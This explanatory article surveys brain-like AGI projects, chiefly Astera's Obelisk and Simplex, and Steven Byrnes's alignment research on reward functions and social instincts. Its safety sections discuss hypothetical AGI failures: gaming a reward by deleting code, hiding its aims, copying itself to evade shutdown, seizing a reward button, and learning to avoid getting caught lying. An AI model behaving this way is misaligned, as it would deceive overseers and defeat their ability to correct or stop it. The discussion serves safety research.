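# Brain-like AGI projects that hosted alignment research: Astera's Obelisk, GoodAI and others

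## Brain-like AGI and the reasons to study its safety before it exists

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would learn and make decisions on the same principles as the human brain. A handful of organisations are trying to build it or paying others to try, and a few of these also pay researchers to study its dangers and work out how to make it safe before it exists. The main examples are the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, and GoodAI, a company in Prague.

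*What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) describes AGI as the stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task, and notes that researchers have no agreed definition. A workable definition is AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can. Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, uses a more demanding definition, in which AGI can do everything that people, and whole societies of people, can do without outside help.

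In reinforcement learning, the system acts, a piece of code called the reward function turns what happened into a number, and training adjusts the system to act in ways that bring higher numbers. Alignment research tries to make AI systems want or do what their makers and users intend. Byrnes (2026), in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, narrows this to the technical problem of building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are. An AGI that wants only to design a better solar cell would count as aligned if that is what its designers intended.

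Reward functions can go wrong even on small tasks. Byrnes mentions a programmer who wants a file of graphics code to be free of memory leaks, bugs in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs. Suppose the programmer trains a system by reinforcement learning, with a reward function that subtracts a point for every leak an automatic checker finds. Carefully repairing the code earns zero, the best possible score, but so does deleting the file, which is quicker. If the programmer adds a penalty for missing code, the system may fill the file with code that does nothing and therefore leaks nothing.

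This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. Byrnes thinks better wording cannot fix it, because people use reinforcement learning to find solutions they would not have thought of, and loopholes are among them. He grants that current coding assistants will rarely delete the file. He attributes this to language models getting most of their ability from imitating human text, since human programmers seldom fix a leak that way, whereas an agent that learns mainly from reward has no such habit.

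### Copying a brain, borrowing from it, and borrowing its name

One way to build a brain-like machine would be whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into software, neuron by neuron. This would require a map of every connection, and the copy would have the person's memories and habits as well as the ability to learn.

Brain-like AGI in Byrnes's sense requires much less, because its builders need the brain's learning algorithm but not what any particular brain has learned. Byrnes points out that many programmers can train an image classifier, though nobody could explain step by step what its hundred million parameters do. Similarly, people could write down the brain's learning algorithm long before anyone can explain how an adult does mental arithmetic. They could also leave out the cell chemistry and the brainstem circuitry that controls vomiting. Engineers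 who found the same algorithm without studying neuroscience would also have built brain-like AGI.

Byrnes believes the algorithm is a still-undiscovered variety of model-based reinforcement learning. Such a system learns to predict consequences, then uses reward to choose among the futures it predicts. In people, inborn drives serve as the reward function, making pain bad and eating when hungry good. Programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function into its source code, but they could not expect decent behavior if they left it out. Byrnes observes that MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of this general type, would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero.

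"Brain-inspired" is a much looser term. Artificial neural networks took their name and first inspiration from brain cells, so a company can apply the label to nearly any modern AI, including the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's large language models. The label is informative when the builders can name the principle they took from the brain and the system would work differently without it.

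### Why not wait?

AI developers cope with bad reward functions by trial and error. They train an agent and watch it. If it misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this loop to keep working for quite a while, and to keep producing impressive demonstrations and profits, even if nobody makes any progress on alignment.

An off switch may not be enough to keep a brain-like AGI safe, because a system that plans well enough will allow for the chance that its programmers intervene. It might hide its aims, gather resources and copy itself elsewhere before they try to turn it off, and by then turning it off would no longer work. This applies only if the system cares how the world turns out weeks or months ahead, since only then does it benefit from increasing its own future options. Byrnes expects an AGI with no such preferences to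 achieve little and to lose out to one built by a less careful competitor. He does not claim that every AGI must have only preferences of that kind, since people have a mixture and still built science and the world economy.

If he is right, years of successful debugging are poor evidence that the next round will succeed, and the first serious failure may leave no chance to correct it. This is the reason to begin safety research early. One objection is that researchers cannot test a machine nobody has specified, and may spend a decade on the wrong design. Byrnes answers that they can study the brain now, but this helps only if AGI turns out to resemble the brain.

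### The wager that transformers will stall

Most of the brain-like projects rest on a guess that transformers, however large, will stop short of AGI. Byrnes states this view without hedging in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He estimates that probably more than 95 per cent of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to scale up to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

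His main argument is that imitation gives a model what people have already worked out and little power to go beyond it. Human beings developed language, science and a hundred-trillion-dollar economy from nothing, and he argues that billions of today's language models, left to themselves for thousands of years, would not. A second argument, explained in the news site Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, is that language models have no equivalent of the brain's hippocampus, which stores new experiences quickly without overwriting old ones. For example, a user who praises a model's answer does not change its weights. Many researchers regard the lack of continual learning as a large obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the largest.

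Events in 2026 have weakened the first argument. Language models now finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it working with the company's model Claude, and no human text contained a proof for the model to imitate. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check mathematical arguments, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checkers the next day.

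There is also evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied AI research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), summarising the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the speedup, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop it from growing.

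Byrnes's stricter definition requires an AI to be able to write a business plan, found the company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars of annual revenue, with no human intervention. In January 2026 he judged that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. They could do pieces of the work, but someone had to keep assigning the pieces and coordinating the project.

The Riemann proof fits that description better than its fame suggests. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) relates Alpöge's account that he picked the problem, began with an easier version of it, and steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. In its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) likewise found a substantial step up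 on tasks whose results a computer can check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

AI models lag in judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, which had been doubling every four months, and added more open-ended work. One new task was to design an evaluation that METR could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful, although the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard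 for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts extrapolated from benchmarks with the companies' own records. For tasks that a model completes four times out of five, the forecast task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI sees internally and 41 times what Google sees.

These gaps are real, but they narrow every few months, so they don't show that progress has stalled. The wager is hard to refute mostly because nobody has a test for years of unsupervised work, and a sceptic may fairly complain that Byrnes has chosen a yardstick no one is going to apply. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) offers a test that is easier to apply day to day. He borrows Byrnes's remark that skilled immigrants fit into an economy at once, and that real AGI would do the same. On this view, if firms have to reorganise themselves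 around a model, the model still lacks something.

Reinforcement learning, rather than imitation, has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, as Newsroom America notes. Byrnes credited imitation with keeping language models fairly obedient. The more of their skill comes from reward, the more the problem of the deleted file applies to transformers too, so research on reward functions is useful even if he loses his bet. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* with a background in modelling the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, proposed another middle course, in which AGI is a language model with some extra parts attached. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks the important difference is in the cortex itself.

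Even if the wager is right, it doesn't leave much time. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) accepts it for the sake of argument and applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a thing which has lasted some number of years will last about as many again. In its usual form, if the last breakthrough came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than *x* further years for the next is *a*/(*a* + *x*). Transformers are nine years old, which gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a one-in-four chance within three. For an advance on the scale of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is an even chance within sixteen years and a one-in-four chance within about five. The method is crude, since each estimate rests on one past event, and it gives no reason to think that the next advance will come from studying the brain. Byrnes's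 own forecast for superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years, though he is not confident in either end of the range.

### Building it and studying its dangers under one roof

A safety researcher inside an AGI project can see unfinished designs and run the real code, while outsiders have to guess at both. The researcher may also be able to change what gets built. Byrnes complains that reinforcement learning specialists have always cared more about how to maximise a reward function than about what the function should be, so a team without safety researchers is likely to leave the choice of reward function until late. Safety research also serves the project's own interests. Some able engineers will not join an AGI project that ignores the risks, and a safety programme reassures donors and critics whether or not it finds anything.

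Access to a developer's internal work comes with limits on what researchers can publish. METR, an outside evaluator, could state its main conclusions freely after its work at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might speed up other developers. A researcher employed by the company has less standing to object to such a decision, or even to mention it.

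The standard worry about hosting alignment research at an AGI project is that it could hasten the danger it is meant to reduce. Association with a respected safety researcher makes a project look responsible, which helps it hire and raise money. The research may also help the project more directly, because explaining how a brain-like system would acquire its motives requires explaining much of how it would work. For example, Byrnes lists a built-in curiosity drive among the few interesting ideas that the study of reward functions has produced, and a curious agent is also a better learner.

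This worry is especially strong for brain-like AGI, because the computing power already exists and only an idea is missing. Alexander expects the large laboratories to stay with transformers for as long as scaling works. If it stopped working, they would try whatever alternative proposals were available and put enormous computing power behind the ones that worked. A small project's paper could be one of those proposals. The defence of hosting alignment research is that someone will probably find the algorithm anyway, and it would be better if they had already thought about what reward function to give it. The strength of that defence depends on how much the safety researchers give the builders and whether the builders listen to them.

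Loose talk of "safe, brain-inspired AI" makes it look as if more organisations combine brain-like AGI development with alignment research than actually do. A stricter test counts only organisations that build general AI on principles taken from the brain, or fund people who do, and that also pay identifiable people to do alignment work. Those people must have published some of that work.

Anthropic and OpenAI fail the first part of the test because they build on transformers, whatever the size of their safety teams. A neuroscience laboratory that isn't trying to build general AI also fails it. A founder who talks about safety in interviews but employs nobody to work on it fails the second part. The third part is the harshest, because it can exclude an organisation that does excellent work but keeps it secret for good reasons. Outsiders cannot tell whether such research was withheld or never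 done. The test does not require safety researchers to influence the builders, so an organisation can pass even if its engineers have never read its safety research.

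## How Astera pays for AGI building and safety research

Jed McCaleb and Seemay Chou founded the Astera Institute in 2020, and Astera names both as its funders. McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency by founding Ripple and Stellar. Chou, his spouse, was a biology professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026), QOSHE's copy of a March 2026 Forbes profile, estimates McCaleb's crypto fortune at about $3.9 billion. He told Forbes that he had wanted to work on AI the whole time and that crypto had been "a big detour". In 2025 the couple signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth.

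Astera is a private foundation that hires scientists and runs laboratories as well as making grants. Astera's *Research Scientist*, a job advertisement from February 2026, puts the endowment at more than $3 billion. The foundation also invests in companies. Astera explains that an investment, unlike a grant, sometimes returns money that can go to another project.

McCaleb both funds and runs the AI work. Astera's *Jed McCaleb* gives his title as co-founder and CEO of Neuro & AGI, while Chou is president of the foundation. If the work started to look dangerous, McCaleb would have to decide whether to stop funding a project he leads, unlike a donor who supports someone else's laboratory. He also spends several days a week at Vast, his space station company, so the people he has hired make many of the daily decisions.

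### What Obelisk set out to build

Astera has had an AGI laboratory, Obelisk, since the institute was founded. In a job advertisement circulating by May 2024, Astera said the laboratory's mission was to produce AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way" and listed three research problems. Its 2025 description of the programme, *Charting a path towards thinking machines*, includes the same three.

One problem is continual learning, the ability to keep adapting as surroundings change, which language models lack. Another is how an agent that is seldom rewarded can work out which of its actions earned the reward, such as which of a thousand moves led a player to treasure in a game with a lot of luck. The third is how higher-level planning arises, so that an agent can decide to build a shelter without first thinking through every swing of the axe.

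In its 2024 advertisement, Obelisk sought specialists in meta-learning (training a system to become better at learning) and long-term memory, as well as people who could give an agent objectives of its own, such as curiosity. The project used the PyTorch software library and a cluster of Nvidia chips that Astera owned. Because Obelisk had no outside funding, recruits would not have to chase trends or make products.

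To measure progress, the team built reinforcement learning tasks at which people do much better than the best AI. The tasks run on Minetest, an open-source game engine for worlds made of blocks that a player can dig up and stack, much like Minecraft. Such a world is a good place to study rare rewards, as EleutherAI's work shows. EleutherAI, a research group unconnected with Obelisk, built its own Minetest tools for alignment research and tried to train an agent to break wood. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the agent failed completely, flailing about and almost never hitting a block that carried a reward.

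EleutherAI's researchers got the agent to learn by keeping its digging action always on and removing most of its other choices. They also rewarded jumping and used the game's code to reward intermediate steps, such as getting close to a tree. The trained agent could find and chop trees, but only because people had worked out most of the useful steps for it. An agent that solved Obelisk's second problem would not need that help.

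It is unclear how far Obelisk's own agents have progressed. Andrew Keenan Richardson, an Astera researcher, wrote in an undated forum comment that the team published open-source code on GitHub and was considering making it closed-source at some point for safety reasons. He was replying to a critic who had accused the team of not caring about protecting its code and models from malicious people. Richardson denied this but conceded that nobody on the team was working on the protections the critic had suggested.

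Obelisk did not have to publish, and Astera presented this as one of the lab's attractions. In December 2025, Astera (2025) looked back on the lab's first five years. It described the hypothesis Obelisk had pursued, that natural intelligence uses computational principles missing from current AI, but mentioned no results. Five years without a public breakthrough is ordinary in basic research, but Astera was about to increase its spending enormously, and outsiders had no demonstration by which to judge whether the approach justified the increase.

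### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

The hiring of Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist best known for working out how the brain represents faces and objects, prompted that look back. She became chief scientist of Astera Neuro, a new division with at least $600 million to spend over ten years. Her team's work is based on the hypothesis (Astera's word) that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic elements according to rules, much as a language builds sentences from words.

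In the first stage of the planned test, researchers will record from very large numbers of neurons while an animal sees and does many different things, and try to work out the code. In the second, they will write patterns of activity into the brain and check whether these produce the perceptions that the code predicts. According to Forbes, the work begins with mice in mazes, wearing tiny brain-computer interfaces, and the team plans to move on to monkeys and people. Astera wants the findings to shape its AI engineers' designs, and the engineers' difficulties to suggest new experiments.

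Two months later, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced George as the new head of AI and more than $1 billion for the AGI work over the coming decade. George had spent some twenty years trying to turn ideas about the cortex into software. At Numenta, which he founded with the inventor Jeff Hawkins, he helped develop a theory of how the neocortex learns. At his next company, Vicarious, he built a vision system that learned to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, from about as few examples as a person would need. Alphabet bought Vicarious, and George moved to Google DeepMind.

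Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla came with George from DeepMind to lead research on world models, the part of an AI system that predicts what will happen next. He plans to build them from layers of hidden variables, which the system infers because it cannot observe them directly. The upper layers would represent large, slow-changing things and the lower ones would represent detail, which should make it easier to plan far ahead. George told Forbes he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year.

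Forbes counts the two commitments separately, so together they come to at least $1.6 billion, or about $160 million a year. That is a lot for a laboratory of 30 people and some neuroscientists, but modest for the industry. AMI, the company Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta, raised $1 billion in its first round. Astera cannot match OpenAI's pay and hopes to attract people who care about the mission. George thinks philanthropy suits the work better than venture capital at this stage, because a startup always has to prepare a demonstration to raise its next round of funding.

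Neither announcement sets aside a sum for safety research. The closest public figure is the salary range of $180,000 to $400,000 that Astera's *Senior Research Scientist* lists for a senior post in Simplex, the team that leads Astera's safety work.

George's arrival also widened the research programme. Astera's *Neuroscience-informed approach to engineering intelligence* (2026) keeps the three earlier problems and adds three more: which structures an agent needs for advanced reasoning, such as considering what would have happened if things had gone differently; how it can learn layered world models efficiently; and what engineers can learn from the neocortex about planning flexibly and learning from little data.

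The recruitment notices are more specific about the kind of machine Astera wants to build. In 2025, Astera's *AI Researcher* invited applicants to work on new forms of reinforcement learning and on agents "capable of self-improvement". In 2026, Astera was hiring for hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of an agent sets goals and another works out how to reach them. Such agents learn from reward and plan ahead, the combination that worries Byrnes most.

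### Where the safety researchers sit

Astera pays for safety research through two separate channels, one of which is its fellowships. Its Fellows include Steven Byrnes; Randall O'Reilly, who builds computer models of the brain at the University of California, Davis; and Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who writes about how science works. The foundation usually supports Fellows for several years and promises them "maximum autonomy". Of these three, Astera describes only Byrnes as working on AGI safety. He works from the Boston area, across the country from the laboratory.

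The other channel is Simplex, which studies how neural networks represent the world internally. In August 2025, *Understanding intelligence* (Mahalingam, 2025), an interview on Astera's website, still described Simplex as a separate research organisation with an Astera grant. By February 2026 it was part of Astera. The *Research Scientist* advertisement says that Simplex leads the safety effort within Obelisk and has a second team in London, and that the person hired will be an Astera employee. Astera's *Adam Shai* lists Shai, one of Simplex's two founders, as "Simplex Co-Lead - Obelisk".

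In 2024 the name Obelisk referred to Astera's AGI laboratory. By early 2026 it also included the neuroscientists and Simplex, and the February advertisement uses it to cover Neuro, AGI and Safety. A month later Astera's *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines* called the three efforts Neuroscience, Neuro-AI and AI Safety. By November Astera had shortened these to Neuro, AI and AI Safety, and had dropped Obelisk from the name of the overall programme, which was now called Neuro-AI.

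The shifting names may have helped a mistake spread. *What is Obelisk's research agenda?*, an undated explainer, calls Obelisk a laboratory "focused on brainlike AGI safety" as well as on building brain-like AGI. It says Obelisk is exploring two routes to alignment. In the first, "controlled AGI", an automatic system assesses the AI's thoughts and makes it cautious about extending its values to new situations. In the second, "social-instinct AGI", designers work out what produces kinship and love in people and build an idealised version into the AI.

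Both ideas come from Byrnes, and neither is among the problems Obelisk set out to solve. Crediting them to Obelisk wrongly suggests that its engineers are working on what motives their machine will have. Obelisk's second problem does concern reward, but it is about how an agent can learn from a reward that somebody has already defined, while Byrnes asks what the reward should be. Curiosity is a partial exception, because it is a motive and Obelisk did want to study it, but it doesn't make an agent considerate.

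Simplex does not fill this gap either. It studies what networks represent and compute, and its best evidence so far comes from transformers. A method for reading an AI's thoughts could be very useful for checking its motives, but somebody would still have to decide what those motives should be. At Astera, that question is mainly Byrnes's subject, and he works outside the laboratory.

### What Astera claims about safety

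Astera makes its most careful claim in its 2025 description of Obelisk: "Some paths to AGI are probably more safe than others." If researchers found that a particular brain-like design was much safer than the alternatives, or much more dangerous, that knowledge could steer the whole field in a better direction. The current version, Astera's *AI Safety*, makes almost the same claim and still allows that a design could turn out to be safer or more dangerous.

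Different designs presumably do fail in different ways, and it would be useful to know which fail worst. But this gives no reason to think brain-like designs are safer, and Byrnes suggests they may be more dangerous because a brain-like agent would lack the habits that language models pick up by imitating people. If he is right, Astera is exploring the more dangerous path, and its research would be very valuable for revealing this before anyone builds such an agent, provided that Astera then stopped.

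McCaleb is more hopeful in his announcement of George's appointment. He says that nobody knows how to keep current AI systems' goals aligned with human values in situations they were not trained for, and that nobody can reliably explain their decisions. He proposes that biological principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive". Astera's earlier announcement that it had hired Tsao similarly said that the brain's strategies could reveal kinds of AI "naturally aligned with human cognition", but it did not attribute any view on safety to Tsao herself.

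These two passages use "aligned" to describe how a system thinks, while alignment research uses it to describe what a system wants. A machine could see the world exactly as people do without caring what happens to them, just as a skilled confidence trickster can understand his victims very well. Thinking in human categories might still help, because the machine would be more likely to understand people when they explained what they meant. But it would also have to care about what they meant, and neither announcement explains why it would.

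Byrnes believes that it would have to come from inborn drives, which in people depend mainly on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Astera's engineers, however, are studying the neocortex. McCaleb says that transformers lack motivation, planning and decision-making, but in the Forbes interview he counts motivation among the abilities that AI still needs. On that view, adding motivation is one more engineering task on the way to AGI, which leaves open which motivation to add.

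McCaleb also told Forbes that there is "a better chance we can understand" an AI that works more like the human brain than one that is mathematical and alien. George hopes for designs that are more transparent and controllable than today's. This part of the case can at least be tested, for example by Tsao's experiments. If her team can write a pattern into a brain and correctly predict what the subject will perceive, that would show that some of the brain's code is readable. Engineers might then be able to build a machine with a similar code.

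The evidence so far suggests that brain-like AI would not be easier to understand than a transformer. Astera says that nobody yet understands how the brain plans, imagines or builds a coherent model of the world. Engineers can record every number inside an artificial network and rerun it as often as they like, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. And according to the February advertisement, Simplex has confirmed its theory experimentally in transformers, the design that McCaleb considers hard to interpret. A brain-like AI could still be easier to interpret than a transformer, but its builder would have to aim for that, because resembling the brain doesn't in itself make a system easier to understand.

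Late in 2026 Astera describes the purpose of the whole programme in a way that doesn't quite match any of these claims. It says there is a real risk that AI could destroy what humans care about, and that even in the most optimistic scenarios people will have to change over the next few decades to stay relevant. Neuro-AI, it says, exists to help them do that. Forbes reports that researchers there talk about "uploading" knowledge into the brain, such as directions through a maze the person has never seen. On this view, enhancing people is part of the response to powerful AI. Enhancement does nothing to make the first powerful AI safe, and it would come too late if that AI arrived first.

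### George and Byrnes

Before George joined Astera, Faggella interviewed him for a podcast series while he was at DeepMind. The interview, *Dileep George*, summarizes his view in its subtitle, "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor". George expected AI to develop gradually, and he thought people would notice any trouble it caused along the way and adapt.

Byrnes answered him at length. He agreed with George on much, including that language models are the wrong kind of algorithm for AGI and that the right kind is probably a learning algorithm used throughout the cortex. But he objected to the order of work. George wanted to discover how the cortical algorithm works, while Byrnes wanted researchers to first find out how to give such a system good motives, and he did not think that more knowledge of the cortex would help them do it. He could not recall ever hearing George discuss the motivation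 of an AGI.

He also doubted that gradual progress would give much warning. A new kind of algorithm attracts little attention while it performs worse than language models, and by the time it overtakes them, most of the technical work may be finished. And if a system hid its aims until it was powerful, accidents would not become more frequent as the danger grew.

George could reply, as other critics of early safety research do, that a plan for an unknown algorithm may prove useless. Byrnes doubts that people who wait will learn what they need in time, and that everyone with the algorithm will hold back while they learn.

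George now directs AI research at Astera, which also pays Byrnes. Astera deserves some credit for this, since few organisations support a critic of their own main project. But Astera has so far sided with George on the point Byrnes considers most important, the order of work. It put more than $1 billion into finding the algorithm, and none of the six problems on its AI agenda is about motives.

### Who could stop an experiment

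The foundation supports Byrnes's work. Two days before George's appointment, McCaleb and Chou (2026), in *Sharpening Astera’s focus*, separated the foundation from the technical divisions. George therefore does not control Byrnes's budget, which leaves Byrnes free to criticise him. The separation also leaves Byrnes with no formal part in the laboratory's decisions, so George can ignore the arguments Byrnes publishes.

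Simplex is closer to the builders, because safety ranks alongside AGI as one of the programme's three efforts and the safety researchers are colleagues of the engineers. But Astera has not said whether Simplex's leaders report to George, McCaleb or someone else. It says it assesses possible harms as the research advances and weighs the consequences before releasing code or results. It does not say who makes the assessment, what would count as too dangerous, or whether a safety researcher who disagreed could block the work, and it has announced no veto or review board.

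The reorganisation probably made an informal veto harder to use. McCaleb and Chou had concluded that technical teams work best like startups, under leaders with real power over technical decisions, and they gave the head of each division "CEO-like authority". This is a sensible way to do difficult research quickly, but it means that a Simplex researcher who thought an experiment too risky would have to persuade the person whose experiment it was or appeal to McCaleb.

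Persuasion may be enough in an organisation this small. Astera's *Careers* page mentions a daily lunch for the whole office, and an engineer may well listen more to a worried colleague there than to a committee. Formal powers can also fail, because a review board whose members all depend on the same donor might never refuse him. McCaleb also has less reason than most chief executives to override a warning, since he has no investors waiting for a product and doesn't need to raise money.

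Persuasion depends on who happens to work at Astera and on one man's continued interest in the answer. Outsiders also cannot check what was said in informal conversations there, though they can check whether a laboratory has followed a written rule, such as one requiring Simplex to examine any self-improving agent before the engineers give it more computing power.

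## Steven Byrnes's research on reward functions and human social instincts

Byrnes, a physicist by training, began blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019, and a grant let him make it his job in 2021. In 2022 he published *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts containing the model of the brain he still uses. Astera began supporting him that August, according to *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025). By then he had finished the series and had rough versions of his two plans for aligning a brain-like AGI.

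Astera has funded his attempt to fill in those plans. By the end of 2024 Byrnes had a proposal for how the brain produces compassion and the wish for approval, and since then he has mostly tried to turn it into something a programmer could write. He compared his work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He revised the introductory series in January 2026. He finds the neuroscience much easier than the alignment work, because its questions certainly have answers and other people's experiments help answer them. Nobody can experiment on a brain-like AGI yet, and the problem of aligning one may have no solution.

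### How the model works

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, produces useless signals at first and improves with experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that run reflexes such as vomiting and supply the reward function. Similarly, a chess program can learn how to play while relying on code written by a programmer to detect checkmate and reward the win.

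Byrnes argues that most of the brain, including the cortex, starts out knowing nothing. This seems hard to reconcile with the fact that a newborn horse can walk within an hour, but he attributes the foal's walking to brainstem reflexes, with little involvement from the cortex. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* he lists Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George as likely allies. He lists Steven Pinker and most other evolutionary psychologists as opponents, since they believe that the cortex comes with inborn modules.

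The dispute matters for safety because, if Pinker's side is right, evolution may have stored part of human decency in the cortex, and engineers would have much more to copy. Byrnes thinks the genetic recipe for compassion and norm-following is equivalent to dozens or hundreds of lines of readable code. His view is supported by the discovery of small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, parenting and sociability. He expects the human hypothalamus to work the same way.

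The two subsystems work together whenever an animal decides what to do. The cortex produces a thought, such as jumping into a lake, and uses its model of the world to predict the consequences, such as getting wet and then cold. Other learned circuits, which AI researchers would call a critic or value function, estimate how much reward the thought will lead to. If the estimate is high, the thought stays in mind and may become an action; otherwise, another thought replaces it. Once the animal acts, the steering subsystem provides the actual reward, and the critic adjusts its estimate accordingly.

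Suppose programmers build an AGI this way and write a reward function that gives one point whenever a supervisor presses a button. At first the AGI acts almost at random. When it happens to do something useful, the supervisor presses the button, and the critic begins to rate the thoughts behind that work more highly. As its model of the world improves, the AGI also learns that the supervisor presses the button when pleased, and that work that looks good pleases the supervisor.

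Byrnes uses the example of a reward button to explain why he doubts that companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kind of alignment research. An AGI that can compare plans it has never tried could do its job well, do it badly and hide the faults, threaten the supervisor, or seize the button and make sure nobody ever got it back. Seizing the button would earn more points than any amount of honest work. A weak AGI would reject that plan because it would fail, so it would look like a good employee. As it became more capable, it would come to expect the plan to succeed, even though its motive had not changed. Until then, the arrangement could be profitable.

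In this example the reward function rewards the wrong thing. Even when the reward function is right, the critic can fail, because it only estimates reward and its estimate may be wrong for a plan unlike anything in its experience. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that researchers who work on language models worry about this in too many cases, since an AGI that never stops learning discovers most of its mistakes as soon as it acts. He makes two exceptions. The AGI may do something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, so the correction comes too late. It may also avoid the experience that would change the critic's estimates, as people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted.

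### Why good behavior in training proves little

Byrnes expects an AGI without inborn social drives to understand people very well but treat them like any other mechanism in its surroundings. He gives the example of someone with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, that the queue leads to ice cream and that nobody minds Ahmed standing there. None of this makes the observer want to join the queue unless he already likes ice cream. Most people would also feel a little pity for Ahmed, or scorn, or a wish to fit in, and Byrnes attributes these reactions to inborn drives.

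Language models are different because they imitate human text. Byrnes attributes 99 per cent of their ability to imitation and illustrates this with invented figures for a hard mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce the proof once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, a network trained to imitate text once in a thousand, and that network after reinforcement learning 30 times in a hundred. If each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit of progress, imitation accounts for about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95 per cent.

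This way of counting favours his argument because it includes the astronomical amount of gibberish that imitation rules out. A mathematician would care much more about the last 8 bits, which turn a model that almost never finds the proof into one that often does.

Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" when it depends only on the agent's outward actions and their results, and he thinks such functions lead capable agents to scheme. Suppose supervisors deduct points whenever they catch the AGI lying. As long as they catch every lie, "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" earn the same score. Once they miss one, an agent that cares only about not getting caught scores higher, and training strengthens that motive. Better supervision makes the misses rarer, but each one still reinforces the motive to avoid getting caught.

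Several readers of *Foom & Doom 2* suggested using a more sophisticated judge, such as a network trained on examples of good conduct or a language model with written principles. One argued that judging is easier than doing, citing the success of spam filters. Byrnes replied that developers improve such filters by fixing them after they fail, which doesn't work against an agent that behaves well until its one chance to take over. A judge capable enough to detect that agent's plans would have to be an aligned AGI.

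Another reader observed that Anthropic had reduced cheating between two versions of Claude. Byrnes accepted that developers can fix cheating they can see. He also thinks imperfect judges work for chatbots only because the training makes small adjustments to skills the chatbots already have. If developers train a chatbot too heavily against such a judge, it produces nonsense that the judge rates highly. A brain-like AGI would have to get all its skills from reward, so its developers could not limit training to small adjustments, and it would competently exploit the judge's mistakes.

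Byrnes's alternative is a reward function that responds to the agent's thoughts as well as its actions. This avoids the problem only if the agent cannot fool the part that reads its thoughts. Otherwise, training could produce thoughts that only register as kind, and the same failure would be harder to see. He also warns against relying on interpretability, because an AGI's model of the world might have millions of constantly changing entries, and a firm that stopped to inspect them would lose to competitors that didn't. But his reward function would need to recognise only a few things, such as the thought that another person is in pain. He believes human brains already do this, which is why he studies them.

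### Two plans and his doubts about both

One of Byrnes's plans is to plant a chosen desire directly in an AGI. Designers would pick something the AGI already understands, such as obeying the law or inventing a better solar cell, and make it want that. This plan belongs to "controlled AGI", which he discusses alongside "social-instinct AGI" in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*. An explainer wrongly credited these two approaches to Obelisk.

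His main objection is that the AGI will keep learning after the designers have finished. A desire to obey the law may change meaning once the AGI has thought of actions that no legislator imagined. The designers could keep correcting the desire with a reward signal, but over time the corrections would shift it towards whatever the signal rewards, including any loopholes. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable. He also dislikes how alien the motives would be, since no agent has ever had them and nobody has experience of how such an agent goes wrong.

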